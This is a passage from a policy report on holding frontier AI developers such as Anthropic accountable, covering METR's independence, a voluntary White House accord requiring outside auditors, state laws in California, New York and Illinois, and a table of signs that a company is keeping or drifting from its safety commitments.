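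Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR. METR's published criticism suggests that it is willing to disagree with Anthropic, but doesn't address whether Anthropic can withdraw that authority. Mission Health's monitor, by contrast, worked under a contract that a court could enforce.

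### Auditors and state laws

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Three states have gone further by passing laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main duties:

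| Law | Takes effect | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, respect protections for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Pay for an independent audit every year from 2028 |

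The accord's minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Until then, the auditors may have little to audit against except each company's own rules.

The state laws should make safety work more visible, and they apply to rivals too, so complying doesn't put any one large developer at a disadvantage. Their penalties are much weaker than Medicare's power to stop paying a hospital. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its third-quarter revenue rate. A company could also follow its published framework exactly and still be unsafe if the framework was weak.

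Amodei now supports federal rules that would let the government block a dangerous model. Lifland's group agrees, because it thinks even flawed government decisions would be better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. But companies also try to shape the rules that will bind them. A leaked Anthropic draft bill would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), did not think it was clearly better than no bill.

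### Signs of retention or drift

The first test comes in January, when Anthropic is due to start the training it delayed to meet a higher standard of security and alignment. Before training begins, it should be able to explain how it met that standard. If it starts on schedule without an explanation, outsiders will not know whether it started because it had met the standard or because the planned date had arrived.

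The size of an AI developer's safety team can be misleading on its own. If a company grows from 2,000 employees to 8,000 and its safety team grows from 200 researchers to 400, the team has doubled but its share of staff has fallen from 10 percent to 5 percent. That share matters because a bigger company usually has more models and experiments to check. The team's share of computing power may be even more informative, since researchers cannot test large models without it.

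| Sign | Would suggest retention | Would suggest drift |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed releases | A company holds back a model while a rival sells a similar one | Pauses come only after public incidents |
| Waiting period | Anthropic extends it towards 60 days | It lapses when a rival catches up |
| Safety research | Keeps its share of staff and computing power | Grows more slowly than the company |
| Outside evaluators | Keep their access after a critical report | Lose access, or have to remove more evidence |
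| OpenAI Foundation | Its safety committee explains when and why it delayed a model | It gives up its special shares before a listing |
| Anthropic's trust | It replaces a director or orders a review over a safety dispute | Founders and employees overrule it |
| Charters | A larger majority becomes necessary to drop the public benefit | The company narrows or drops its stated purpose |

Anthropic's trust could have requested an outside review of the August risk report but had not done so, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. That alone is not mission drift, because METR was already reviewing parts of the report and the trustees may influence the company in private. Their silence would be more worrying if an evaluator reported that Anthropic had crossed one of its own thresholds and the company released the model anyway.
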